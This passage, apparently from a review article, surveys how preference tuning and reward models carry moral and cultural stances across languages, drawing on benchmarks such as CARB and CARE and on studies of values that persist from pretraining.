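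This method could spread English stances to other languages, on purpose or by accident. If English DPO had made a model oppose the death penalty, the implicit reward would probably favour Spanish answers that oppose it too, and the next round would train the model on those answers. Training on UltraFeedback is unlikely to spread stances much, but training on a dataset that pairs opposing political answers could. Yang and colleagues studied general helpfulness and left cultural alignment to future work.

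The same calculation could help researchers measure transfer. Given a Hindi prompt and two Hindi answers, one supporting the death penalty and one opposing it, the difference between the answers' implicit rewards, divided by $\beta$, measures how far English tuning shifted the model toward one answer over the other. Researchers wouldn't have to sample or classify any replies, but they would need many such pairs to estimate the change in a stance.

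### Testing reward models on cultural questions

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer answers that suit a particular culture. Its 8,576 questions in ten languages cover everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and idioms. The questions about values come from the World Values Survey.

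For each question, a reward model has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25%. Language models wrote all the answers, using reference material about the culture in question for the correct answer and material about a different culture for the wrong ones, such as American customs for a question about China.

The table shows the percentage of correct choices for three of the stronger models, all from 2024 or 2025. Qwen3 235B is a general language model prompted to act as a judge, while the other two are reward models that output a score.

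| Model | German | Chinese | English | Vietnamese | Arabic | Average, ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 83.4 | 81.4 | 71.5 | 78.4 | 69.9 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward, based on Gemma 2 27B | 78.1 | 74.9 | 75.9 | 69.9 | 67.6 | 73.0 |
| INF-ORM, based on Llama 3.1 70B | 75.3 | 71.9 | 77.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 | 71.0 |

Prompted judges generally did better than scoring models outside English, but scoring models did best in English. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute the differences between languages largely to the amount and quality of training data.

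The mix of questions probably matters too. Models did best on safety, at around 80%, and worst on values. English, Spanish and Arabic have twice as many value questions as the other languages, because each covers more than one country. Qwen3 235B scored lowest in those three languages. Comparing languages within each subject would be fairer than comparing overall averages.

CARB and the translated RewardBench also measure different abilities. The Skywork reward model based on Qwen3 8B, which Zhang, Basirat and Elliott used for tuning, scored 91.2% on the translated benchmark and 66.6% on CARB. These scores appear to be for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. Much of the gap between them comes from the format. A reward model that won each of three independent comparisons 87% of the time would pick the best of four answers only 66% of the time.

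A better reason to distinguish the two benchmarks is that CARB better predicts the results of tuning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using each of 17 reward models, and tested the tuned models on questions about local culture. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while their scores on the translated RewardBench explained less than 10%. A reward model's general accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will affect a tuned model's performance on cultural questions.

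### When the language changes the score

A reward model may also score the same answer differently in another language. To test this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues kept each prompt in its original language, translated the answer into ten languages and compared the scores.

The results seem to follow the main languages of the base models. The reward model based on Qwen3, which comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, was relatively consistent with Chinese prompts. Two others, based on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, showed a bias towards English. This fits evidence that reward models inherit preferences from their base models, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

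The test also mixes two effects. When the prompt is in Arabic and the answer is in Spanish, a low score may be a reasonable penalty for answering in the wrong language. It would be clearer to translate the prompt and the answer together. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) does this in a study that includes four reward models and 23 languages, using prompts and answers with the same meaning in every language. As its title suggests, it describes a bias towards languages with less training text, rather than towards English.

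For DPO, a reward model bias that affects every answer in a language equally is harmless as long as both answers in each pair are in that language. A bias that changes which answer scores higher is more serious. If a reward model scores the answer in favour of immigration higher in English but the one against it higher in Polish, DPO would train the language model towards opposite stances in the two languages.

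Zhang, Chen and colleagues also checked what the scores depend on. They changed the central claim in some answers, for example from saying that Chinese people value collectivism to saying that they value individualism. In other answers they changed only the language, the wording or explicit mentions of the culture. The best reward models' scores changed most when the claim changed. Weaker models' scores changed more with the superficial edits, so tuning with these models might reward answers for sounding local.

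Retraining on preference data that includes cultural questions can help. It raised one 7-billion-parameter reward model from 54.6% to 75.5% on CARB's Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions. A method developed by CARB's creators, which has a model write down cultural criteria before judging, reached 78.8% at the same size, so most of the improvement seems to come from the data. But CARB's creators also built part of the training set, so the gain might be smaller on someone else's questions.

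### Ranking contested moral answers

A reward model can be good at choosing helpful answers in Polish and still rank answers about abortion in a way that most Polish speakers would reject. Speakers of every language should prefer a correct explanation of a tax form to an incorrect one, but when two clear and accurate answers take opposite sides on abortion, the better one depends on who is judging.

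Translated benchmarks cannot detect this problem, because their labels come from the English originals. Suppose that 2% of the pairs in a benchmark concern contested moral questions, and that Polish speakers would reverse half of those labels. A reward model that matched all the English labels would score 100%. Relabelling the benchmark with Polish judgments would lower that score by only one point, even though the model would be wrong about half of the contested pairs.

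CARB comes closer, but it tests whether a reward model recognises an answer as typical of a culture. In the example about collectivism, a Chinese speaker who values individualism might disagree with the "correct" answer. The annotators were students who studied the reference material before judging and were not necessarily members of each culture. They agreed only 72% of the time about whether the correct answers were appropriate.

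Multilingual reward models are tested in similar ways. *mR3* (2025) presents reward models that reason about answers in many languages and describes benchmarks for chat, safety, knowledge, mathematics and toxicity. None of these benchmarks measures whether a reward model agrees with local speakers on a contested moral question.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that language models' moral judgments only partly matched native speakers' values, and in different ways in each language. Many reward models are language models prompted to judge answers, so their scores may also differ from those values. However, the study did not test how the models score other models' answers.

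No published study seems to have trained separate reward models on speakers' own judgments in several languages and compared how the models rank opposing answers to moral questions. It is therefore unknown whether an English reward model would agree with Polish speakers, for example, less often than a Polish one would.

Giving each language its own reward model would not account for disagreement among speakers of that language. Spanish speakers in Spain and Mexico may disagree, as may Arabic speakers in Iraq and Jordan, but CARB groups each pair under one language. People within a country also disagree. Preference tuning can turn a 60% majority into a nearly fixed stance, and separate reward models could do the same in each language.

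Researchers could test whether each language needs its own reward model by writing pairs of Polish answers, some differing in helpfulness and others only in their stance on abortion. Polish speakers would choose an answer from each pair, and the researchers would check how often an English and a Polish reward model each matched those choices. They would also need to measure how often two Polish speakers agree, since a reward model cannot match both when they disagree.

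If the English reward model matched the Polish one on helpfulness but did worse on abortion, developers could keep using the English model for ordinary prompts and collect local judgments only for contested ones. The Apertus team similarly used its charter only for controversial prompts.

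## Preference data translated into or collected in other languages

A Hindi preference dataset can be translated from English or collected from Hindi speakers. Translated data can teach a model to write better Hindi, but when two answers express opposing values, the preferred answer is still the one preferred in the English data. Data collected from Hindi speakers can also teach the model their values, if the annotators chose between answers that expressed different values.

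Both translated preference data and preference data collected in other languages have improved how small open models perform outside English. But most of the tests measured overall quality, cultural appropriateness or safety, so they are weak evidence about the models' stances on contested moral questions.

### One prompt about grief

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One answer offers comfort through the user's faith, and another says that healing takes time, without mentioning religion. To illustrate with invented numbers, 70% of American annotators might prefer the secular answer, while 70% of Hindi-speaking annotators in India might prefer the religious one.

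If a developer translates the English pairs into Hindi, the labels stay the same. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the earlier formula for conflicting preferences gives a shift of about 8.5 in log-odds towards the secular answer in Hindi. Pairs judged by Hindi speakers would give an equal shift towards the religious answer. In either case, a model that started at 50% would end up giving the favoured answer more than 99.9% of the time. The native data would therefore suit most Hindi speakers better, but the other 30% would get an answer they like less.

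Native annotators can't choose a religious answer if none of the options is religious. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* sampled sets of four answers to everyday prompts from 21 models. On average, only 15% of the sets included an answer that leaned towards traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority. When a model was instead asked to write four answers that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%.

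Deliberately varying the candidate answers made a large difference to training. Llama 3.1 8B was tuned with SFT and then DPO to favour traditional answers, with GPT-4o choosing the more traditional answer in each pair. GPT-4o rated the tuned model's replies as more traditional than the original's 56% of the time when the training answers came from ordinary sampling of 21 models, and 81% of the time when they were deliberately varied. Ordinary sampling seems to produce pairs of answers that differ little in values, and native annotators would face the same problem.

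To show whose values a dataset contains, developers would need to publish where the annotators for each language live, who wrote the prompts, and whether people or models chose the preferred answers, in addition to the percentage of data in each language. Meta's figure of 5% multilingual comparisons for Llama 3, for example, doesn't alone show who judged the answers or whether the answers differed in values.

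### What translated pairs teach

*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) tested preference tuning in 23 languages. The researchers translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages and collected two answers to each. Cohere's Command model generated one answer in English, which was then machine-translated, and Command R+ generated the other directly in the target language. The researchers then used a Cohere reward model to pick the preferred one.

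The reward model rejected the translated answer 91% of the time. These labels suit the researchers' goal of steering the model away from the stilted style of machine translation. But a pair about grief would mostly teach the model to sound natural in Hindi, with little about whether to mention faith.

Dang and colleagues tuned Aya 23 8B, which had no prior preference tuning, and used GPT-4 Turbo to compare its answers with the original model's. After DPO on 50,000 English pairs, the tuned model won an average of 43.3% of comparisons across the 23 languages, compared with 47.0% when the same number of pairs was spread over all 23. A win rate below 50% doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse, because the judge could declare a tie.

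Languages with no training data benefited too. In the best case, their average win rate rose from 46.3% after English-only tuning to 54.9% after tuning in five languages. RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method in which a reward model scores new answers that the model generates during training, beat DPO in these languages by up to 8.3 points.

These results show that tuning in several languages can improve answers in others, but they leave open whether it changes stances, because the main test set deliberately avoids prompts with cultural or geographic references.

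A newer method goes further in using English preferences to guide other languages. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, took 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and had GPT-5 translate them into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. For each prompt in a target language such as Bengali, they ranked four answers:

1. the preferred answer in Bengali
2. the preferred answer in English
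3. the rejected answer in Bengali
4. the rejected answer in English

The loss adds up a DPO-like term for each of the six pairs in the ranking:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \succ j} \Delta_{ij}\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the implicit reward of answer $i$, and the weight $\Delta_{ij}$ depends on how the two answers rank. With a single pair and a weight of 1, this is the DPO loss. The full method also trains the model to imitate the top-ranked answer.

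This ranking makes sense for a question about tax forms, where a correct answer in English may help a Bengali speaker more than a wrong one in Bengali. It makes less sense for the prompt about grief. If English annotators preferred the secular answer, the method would train the model to rank a secular answer in English above a religious answer in Bengali, even though the user wrote in Bengali. The effect on stances was probably small in this study because the two answers in most UltraFeedback pairs express similar values.

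Lee and colleagues report better answers, especially in languages with less training text. With Llama 3 8B, the length-adjusted win rate against the SFT model was 53.9% in Bengali, compared with 34.8% for ordinary DPO on the same translated data. In Chinese, the rates were 62.5% and 60.2%. The judge also penalised answers in the wrong language, so some of the improvement may come from answering in the right language more often. Llama 2 7B still lost to its own SFT version in Swahili and Bengali. All three models in the study are old.

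### Learning from 100 local judgments

A developer who can afford only a few native judgments could first train on other languages. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, look for starting parameters that adapt quickly to a new language. Ordinary joint training minimises the average loss over all the languages. Their method instead minimises the average loss after one further training step in each language:

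$$\mathcal{L}_M(\omega) = \mathbb{E}_{\ell}\Big[\mathcal{L}_\ell\big(\omega - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_\ell(\omega)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\omega$ is the parameters, $\mathcal{L}_\ell$ is the preference loss in language $\ell$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The researchers then train the model on a small dataset in the target language, such as Romanian. In tests on models with 270 million and 7 billion parameters, the method improved win rates by up to 33.4% over the baselines with only 100 target-language pairs.

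If Romanian speakers supplied the 100 judgments, this last stage could pass on some of their values. But if 2% of the pairs concerned religion, only two judgments would be about it. On topics that the Romanian pairs don't cover, the model would probably keep much of what it learned from other languages.

For a simplified reward model, Lin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the distance between the learned starting point and the ideal one. The bound grows in proportion to a measure of how much the languages differ, so it guarantees less when preferences vary more between languages. The experiments measured win rates, so they don't show whether 100 judgments are enough to change a stance.

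### Native judgments on cultural questions

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) collected native speakers' judgments in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. The dataset has 3,490 questions and about 31,700 answers. The researchers kept culturally relevant questions from existing datasets and translated others by hand from English. International students who spoke these languages also wrote 646 new questions, partly inspired by online posts about culture shock.

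Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators rated how well answers from nine models fitted local expectations, on a scale from 1 to 10. A second group rated 75 questions per language, and the two groups agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.92, where 1 means perfect agreement. This suggests that most of the questions had answers that local people broadly accept, which is less likely for questions about abortion.

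DPO used the highest-rated answer to each question as the preferred one and the lowest-rated as the rejected one. GPT-4o then scored the tuned models by comparing their answers to 150 held-out questions per culture with human reference answers. The table shows average scores on Chinese culture after tuning on three datasets of roughly similar size.

| Model | Before tuning | UltraFeedback, translated | HelpSteer3, native and general | CARE, native and cultural |
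|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.13 | 6.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.00 | 7.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 | 4.16 | 3.28 | 4.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.69 | 3.61 |

CARE raised the Chinese scores by 0.48 on average, while translated UltraFeedback raised them by only 0.08. But HelpSteer3, which also contains native judgments, lowered them by 0.25. HelpSteer3's questions are general, so CARE's advantage may come more from its cultural questions than from its native judgments.

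Translated data did much better in Arabic. Translated UltraFeedback raised scores by an average of 0.34, compared with 0.45 for CARE, though UltraFeedback had about three times as many pairs. In Japanese, CARE raised scores by an average of 0.22. To isolate the effect of native judgment, researchers would need to keep CARE's questions and answers, have outsiders judge them too, and train one model on each set of labels.

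For CARE to help, a model also needed some cultural knowledge from earlier training. Tuning on CARE lowered Mistral's score on Chinese cultural entities, such as local foods or places, from 3.03 to 2.43. Extra pretraining and instruction tuning on Japanese text raised Llama 3.1 8B's Japanese score from 2.63 to 5.69, and CARE then raised it to 6.01. Preference data can teach a model which of its possible answers local people prefer, but it seems less able to supply missing knowledge.

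Guo and colleagues also tested whether training on questions about other cultures improves a model's scores on the local culture. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on equal numbers of preference pairs about the local culture, foreign cultures, or a mixture of both. The mixture gave the best scores on local culture, while foreign pairs alone did worse than local ones. The size of the benefit from mixing is unclear, because the paper reports the same figures (4.69 to 4.87 in Chinese, 2.98 to 3.50 in Arabic) both for adding local pairs and for mixing.

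The foreign pairs in the Chinese data seem to be Chinese speakers' judgments on questions about countries such as Germany, so the experiment doesn't show how Arab speakers' judgments would affect a model's answers in Chinese.

CARE also includes questions asking for opinions on cultural subjects. Llama 3.1's score on these rose from 4.16 to 5.90 in Chinese and from 3.62 to 4.43 in Arabic. This is the closest the study comes to measuring value stances, but the score reflects similarity to a reference answer. It doesn't show which side the model took or how many local people would disagree with it.

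### Local topics without local judgments

For some datasets, local people choose the topics or values but a model makes the judgments. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write roughly 900 harmful prompts in each language. The writers marked each harm as global if people everywhere would recognise it, or local if it depended on cultural or historical context. One local example in Filipino is a question about why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, should not receive an education.

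The researchers had Command R+ rephrase 100 prompts per language to make more training examples. Command R+ and Aya 23 35B each answered these prompts, and GPT-4 chose the preferred answer. The researchers then tuned an early version of Aya 23 8B in six languages, with safety examples making up 15% of the data. The table shows the share of harmful answers after SFT followed by DPO. The starting rates, calculated from the reported reductions, were about 26% for local harms and 36% for global harms.

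| Safety training data | Harmful answers, local prompts | Harmful answers, global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Global harms only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local harms only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on local harms worked best for both types of harm, so locally written prompts can help users elsewhere. This makes sense if all the examples train the model towards the same goal of avoiding harm. In French, however, local harms increased even though total harm fell by 32%, and the researchers do not know why.

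GPT-4 was also an imperfect substitute for native judges, missing about half of what they considered harmful. In a sample of answers from the starting model, the judges rated 56.7% as harmful and GPT-4 rated 30.8%. After tuning, the judges rated 30.5% as harmful and GPT-4 rated 14.4%, so the human ratings confirm that the model improved.

For *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 205 people in Sri Lanka, in Sinhala, Tamil and English, about 51 candidate values and kept the 40 that more than half of respondents endorsed. They then used GPT-5-Mini to turn Sri Lankan news stories into about 150,000 short English examples, each explaining how a situation supports one of these values, and used Google Translate to produce the Sinhala versions.

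These are SFT examples rather than preference pairs, but the approach avoids importing another country's list of values. It also favours values that people agree on, such as health, generosity and determination, which few people in any country would reject. It would exclude a value that 45% of Sri Lankans hold strongly.

In the test, the model chooses which of two statements is justifiable, or answers "both" or "neither". The table shows accuracy before and after training on the new examples mixed with 50,000 general Sinhala examples.

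| Model | English, before | English, after | Sinhala, before | Sinhala, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, all parameters trained | 72.9% | 92.5% | 49.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, small add-on trained | 72.6% | 73.6% | 56.3% | 73.5% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, small add-on trained | 81.3% | 73.0% | 65.5% | 40.8% |

Part of Qwen3.5 4B's improvement probably came from learning the answer format. Its share of invalid outputs fell from 18.2% before training to zero afterwards, which could explain about half of its gain in overall accuracy if invalid outputs were counted as wrong. The general Sinhala examples may also have helped, but the study did not include a version of the model trained on those alone.

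Gemma 4 31B, which the researchers did not tune, scored 95.5% in Sinhala, so a good score doesn't require training on Sri Lankan values. The benchmark may largely test language ability and widely shared values. Muthugala and colleagues suggest that Aya's decline came from training settings that didn't suit it, or from the difference between explaining values and choosing among fixed answers. They have not yet produced Tamil training or test data, though Tamil speakers took part in the survey.

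### How much countries disagree

Native data would matter less if speakers of different languages preferred the same answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found that preferences varied widely within each country but little between countries. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests, such as advice on public speaking or a question about the Normans. The answers varied in how traditional or secular they were, and in whether they stressed security or self-expression.

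The researchers suspect the countries looked similar because most of the prompts were not political. The value dimensions originally came from survey questions about God, abortion, homosexuality and national pride, on which countries differ much more. A developer could reasonably conclude that country matters little when users ask for travel advice, but couldn't extend that conclusion to questions about abortion.

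One result that did differ by country was how often participants chose an ordinary reply from Llama 3.3 70B over three answers written to reflect particular values. Americans chose it 61% of the time, compared with 53% for Italians, 51% for the French, 45% for Brazilians and 35% for Indians. Llama's default answers may suit American preferences best, but translation could also have made them less appealing.

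The same project collected Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 preference comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries. 66% of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement that a single label would not show.

Only part of the dataset originated in the target languages. The team had Llama 3.3 70B generate the 1,146 preset prompts in English, told it to avoid politics and several other sensitive subjects, and had professionals translate the results. Annotators also wrote their own prompts, and the instructions suggested religion, family and politics as topics. All annotators needed some English because the instructions were in English and reviewers had to read their explanations. This excluded people who speak only Hindi. The full Indian sample was 69% male.

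Collecting judgments from many countries in English doesn't solve the problem either. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models for particular countries on PRISM, an English preference dataset unrelated to the steering study of the same name. The researchers warn against assuming that the results apply to preferences expressed in Spanish in Chile and Mexico, or in Hebrew in Israel.

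Small groups may also benefit less from a shared dataset. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) used DPO to tune a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the English part of Community Alignment. They grouped annotators by education and measured how strongly the tuned model favoured the answers each group had chosen. The preference tended to be weaker for groups with fewer comparisons, and the overall average did not show this. A language with few comparisons could have the same problem, though the study didn't compare languages.

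### When one community's data affect another

If preference tuning in one language changes stances in others, even good native data can cause trouble. Suppose a developer uses American judgments to make English answers about grief more secular and Indian judgments to make Hindi answers more religious. In a simplified model, the final push in each language is the push from its own data plus a fraction of the push from the other language:

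$$k_{\text{en}} = d_{\text{en}} + t_{\text{hi}\to\text{en}}\,d_{\text{hi}}, \qquad k_{\text{hi}} = d_{\text{hi}} + t_{\text{en}\to\text{hi}}\,d_{\text{en}}$$

Here $d$ is the shift each dataset would cause in its own language, and $t$ is the fraction of that shift that transfers to the other language. Suppose $d_{\text{en}} = 2$, towards secular answers, and $d_{\text{hi}} = -2$, towards religious ones. If half of each shift transfers, the net shifts are 1 in English and −1 in Hindi, so each community gets half the intended change. If everything transfers, the shifts cancel out.

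Transfer could also be stronger in one direction than the other. Suppose the English data pushes a stance by +2 and the Hindi data pushes it by −2, and that 90% of the English push reaches Hindi but only 20% of the Hindi push reaches English. English answers would then shift by 1.6 and Hindi answers by −0.2. The refusal experiments found this kind of asymmetry between English and Latvian, but nobody has established that stances behave the same way.

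Training on both datasets together should reduce the problem. The model's answers can vary with the language of the prompt, and DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. If the English data shift Hindi answers away from the Hindi judgments, the Hindi pairs will gain weight and counteract the shift. This works only for languages with their own data on the topic. If the developer has no Tamil judgments about religious comfort, the Tamil answers will depend on whatever transfers from English and Hindi.

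The mT5 experiments by Choenni and colleagues fit this account, since training in four languages together preserved more of the differences between test languages than training in one. However, those experiments used plain text rather than preference data. Dang and colleagues found that preference tuning can also change a model's answers in languages outside the preference data. The change improved the quality of the answers, but speakers of those languages had no influence on it.

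*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) found that training a shared model for several cultures can make it worse at serving each one, a problem it calls multicultural interference. Its solution is to leave the original model unchanged and train a small add-on for each culture. In tests on five national cultures and ten tasks, this worked better than prompting or other fine-tuning methods. The tasks include detecting offensive language, so the results concern cultural performance more than moral stances.

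Another option is to keep one model but label each judgment with the culture it came from. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) proposes this for conflicting claims about beef, which many people in the United States and China consider healthy but which is prohibited in parts of India. The model could then learn both positions without treating them as contradictory.

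Both solutions require identifying the user's community, and language is a poor guide to that, since many Indians, for example, use assistants in English. Even a correct guess about nationality wouldn't show whether a grieving person wants religious comfort, though the assistant could ask.

Researchers could use Community Alignment to measure the spillover directly. They could tune one copy of a model on the Hindi judgments, another on the French judgments, and a third on both, then test all three in Hindi, French and a language missing from the data. The test would need questions on which Hindi and French speakers disagree, because harmful spillover would look the same as helpful spillover on questions where they agree.

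## Values that remain from pretraining

A finished model may oppose the death penalty in English but support it in Hindi. It may have learned the Hindi stance in pretraining and kept it because English preference tuning had little effect on its Hindi answers. There is good evidence that multilingual models differ between languages before tuning, and that some values survive a lot of preference training. But no published study seems to have followed one model's moral stances in several languages from pretraining through preference tuning, so nobody has shown that a particular difference between languages remains from pretraining.

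### Three premises

The argument rests on three premises:

1. The model's stances differed between languages before tuning.
2. Tuning moved the stance less in some languages than in others, or moved it equally in all of them and left the starting gap in place.
3. The difference in the finished model is what remains of the earlier one.

The third premise doesn't follow from the other two. By the log-odds derivation, the final gap is the starting gap plus any difference between the pushes. SFT can change the gap before preference tuning begins. The table shows four invented histories that all end with a model that agrees with a statement 88% of the time in English (log-odds of 2) and 50% of the time in Hindi (log-odds of 0).

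| History | Log-odds in the base model (English, Hindi) | Log-odds after SFT (English, Hindi) | Push from preference tuning (English, Hindi) | Source of the final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even transfer | 0, −2 | 0, −2 | +2, +2 | Pretraining |
| No transfer | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | +2, 0 | English preference tuning |
| No effect in either language | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | Pretraining |
| Different SFT data | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | +2, +2 | SFT |

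If preference tuning in English shifts Hindi and English stances equally, the gap between them is left over from pretraining, even though tuning fully reached Hindi. If the tuning doesn't transfer, the Hindi stance comes entirely from pretraining, but the gap is new because only the English stance moved. The claim that Hindi users get the values of the pretraining text and the claim that the gap comes from pretraining can therefore each be true without the other.

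### Differences before tuning

Some of the most direct evidence for the first premise predates the wide use of preference tuning. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) studied XLM-R, which was trained on text in many languages, and separate models for English, Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. These models turn sentences into lists of numbers and don't write answers, so the researchers couldn't ask them for a stance.

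Instead, they put verbs into ten question templates in each language, such as "Should I [verb]?". They used clearly good and clearly bad verbs to find the main direction along which the resulting lists of numbers varied. A phrase's position along that direction is its moral score, from about −1 (bad) to 1 (good). The table shows how closely the scores correlated with people's ratings in an online survey.

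| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Separate model for each language | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

XLM-R matched the ratings least well in Czech and Arabic, the two languages with the least pretraining text. It was trained on 4.4 gigabytes of Czech text, while a separate Czech model trained on 80 gigabytes did better. More text made no difference in Arabic. Hämmerl and colleagues suggest that Arabic text may express somewhat different attitudes, but the survey had no ratings specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers to test this.

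Moral scores for Czech and Arabic correlated at 0.78 within XLM-R and at 0.89 between models trained separately on each language. If the differences within XLM-R reflected the cultures behind the text, the separate models should differ at least as much, but they differed less. At least part of the difference therefore seems to come from XLM-R modeling Czech or Arabic poorly, rather than from Czech or Arabic values. German and Chinese scores were closer to English ones within XLM-R than between the separate models, which may mean that English had influenced them before any tuning.

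This method has two drawbacks for studying values that remain from pretraining. First, the raw outputs of XLM-R gave almost random moral scores, so the researchers had to train the models further on translated sentence pairs, which may have brought the languages closer together. Second, correlations ignore differences in level. If every Czech score were 0.2 lower than its English counterpart, the correlation would still be perfect, yet tuning that shifted both languages equally would preserve that gap.

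The mT5 experiments also support the first premise. Choenni and colleagues found that the pretrained models' answers in 13 languages correlated poorly with survey answers from the corresponding countries. Some answers also varied with model size. The three sizes of mT5 agreed with one another on at least 94% of questions in Romanian but on no more than 72% in Serbian. A stance that changes with model size is hard to describe as a value learned from the Serbian text.

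A model's moral and value stances differ between languages before preference tuning. These differences come partly from attitudes in the pretraining text and partly from gaps in the model's knowledge. Preference tuning could leave either in place.

### What tuning leaves in place

The evidence is mixed on whether preference tuning transfers unevenly across languages. Weeber and colleagues found that stances shifted by nearly the same amount in five Western languages. English-only refusal training worked less well in languages such as Latvian and Slovenian, but stances may not follow the same pattern.

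A gap between languages left by pretraining can also persist when preference tuning affects them equally. A similar pattern occurs within English. Earlier work found that language models have covert biases against speakers of African American English, which appear in their responses to the dialect even when race isn't mentioned. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that these biases were present after pretraining and that reinforcement learning from human feedback did not meaningfully change them with any algorithm, dataset or base model tested, including a preference dataset written entirely in African American English. Preference pairs rarely reward treating two dialects alike, so the biases may have survived because nothing in the training counteracted them.

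Tuning may also hide a stance behind neutral answers. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 English sentence openings to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" by predicting disaster for the American people, while the tuned model described the policy neutrally. Tam also scored each hidden state along a direction that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from those by Democratic members. The standard deviation of these scores fell from 0.235 in the base model to 0.07 in the tuned one.

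Tam concludes that tuning left the model's partisan structure intact but disconnected it from the output. The evidence that the structure stayed intact is incomplete, because Tam found the partisan direction in the tuned model and applied it to the base model, which may represent partisanship differently. The change in the output is clearer, and the earlier equations suggest what it would mean for other languages.

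Suppose a base model's answers about abortion are 10% neutral, 72% supportive and 18% opposed, in both English and Hindi. Preference tuning then rewards neutral answers and treats the two sides alike. The table shows the result if tuning raises the log-odds of a neutral answer by 5 in English but by only 1 in Hindi.

| | Neutral | Supportive | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, both languages | 10% | 72% | 18% |
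| English after tuning | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Hindi after tuning | 23% | 61% | 15% |

English users would nearly always get a balanced answer, while most Hindi users would get the base model's stance. Yet supportive answers outnumber opposed ones four to one in both languages. If forcing the model to choose a side preserves that ratio, a questionnaire without a neutral option would show 80% support in both English and Hindi and hide the difference. Researchers who want to find leftover stances therefore need free-text answers as well as forced choices.

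How much tuning changes a model's values also depends on the training method. *Value Drifts* found that ordinary preference tuning usually changes values less than SFT does, and Liu and colleagues showed that a second round of SFT can remove a partisan preference that DPO on balanced data leaves in place. GRPO could not return some of their strongly partisan models to equal agreement with both parties, whatever mix of opinions the data contained. A model trained with GRPO learns only from differences in reward between its own answers, so if they all take the same side, it has almost nothing to learn from. A stance that a model almost always takes in Hindi could survive GRPO for the same reason.

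A model's training history can matter even when its final answers don't show it. Liu and colleagues found that, among models that ended up agreeing with Republicans, steering flipped 16% of answers if the model had been neutral after its first training stage, but only 6% if it had already agreed with Republicans at that stage. These early preferences came from supervised fine-tuning on survey answers, so the experiment is better evidence of how firmly a trained preference can persist than of how values from pretraining do.

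### Reward models that keep their base model's values

The strongest evidence that values from pretraining remain after preference training comes from reward models. Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. This gives a complete ranking of possible one-word replies without sampling. They then checked where two groups of words, taken from lists validated by psychologists, fell in the ranking. One group concerns agency, the pursuit of individual goals, and includes "success" and "skills". The other concerns communion, or relationships with other people, and includes "love" and "friends". They used 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead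 of the greatest.

The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as expected if the rankings reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words. The effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) were 0.40 to 0.43. If the rankings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen ranking from the family that favours a type of word would be higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time.

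That difference is moderate overall but easy to see among the highest-scoring words, which matter most when a reward model steers training. On average, the top ten answers included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models. One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, and the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the Llama-based one gave its highest scores to "Freedom".

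Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the language models underneath, both in their instruction-tuned versions and in the pretrained ones. To compare two models word by word, they used the score

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

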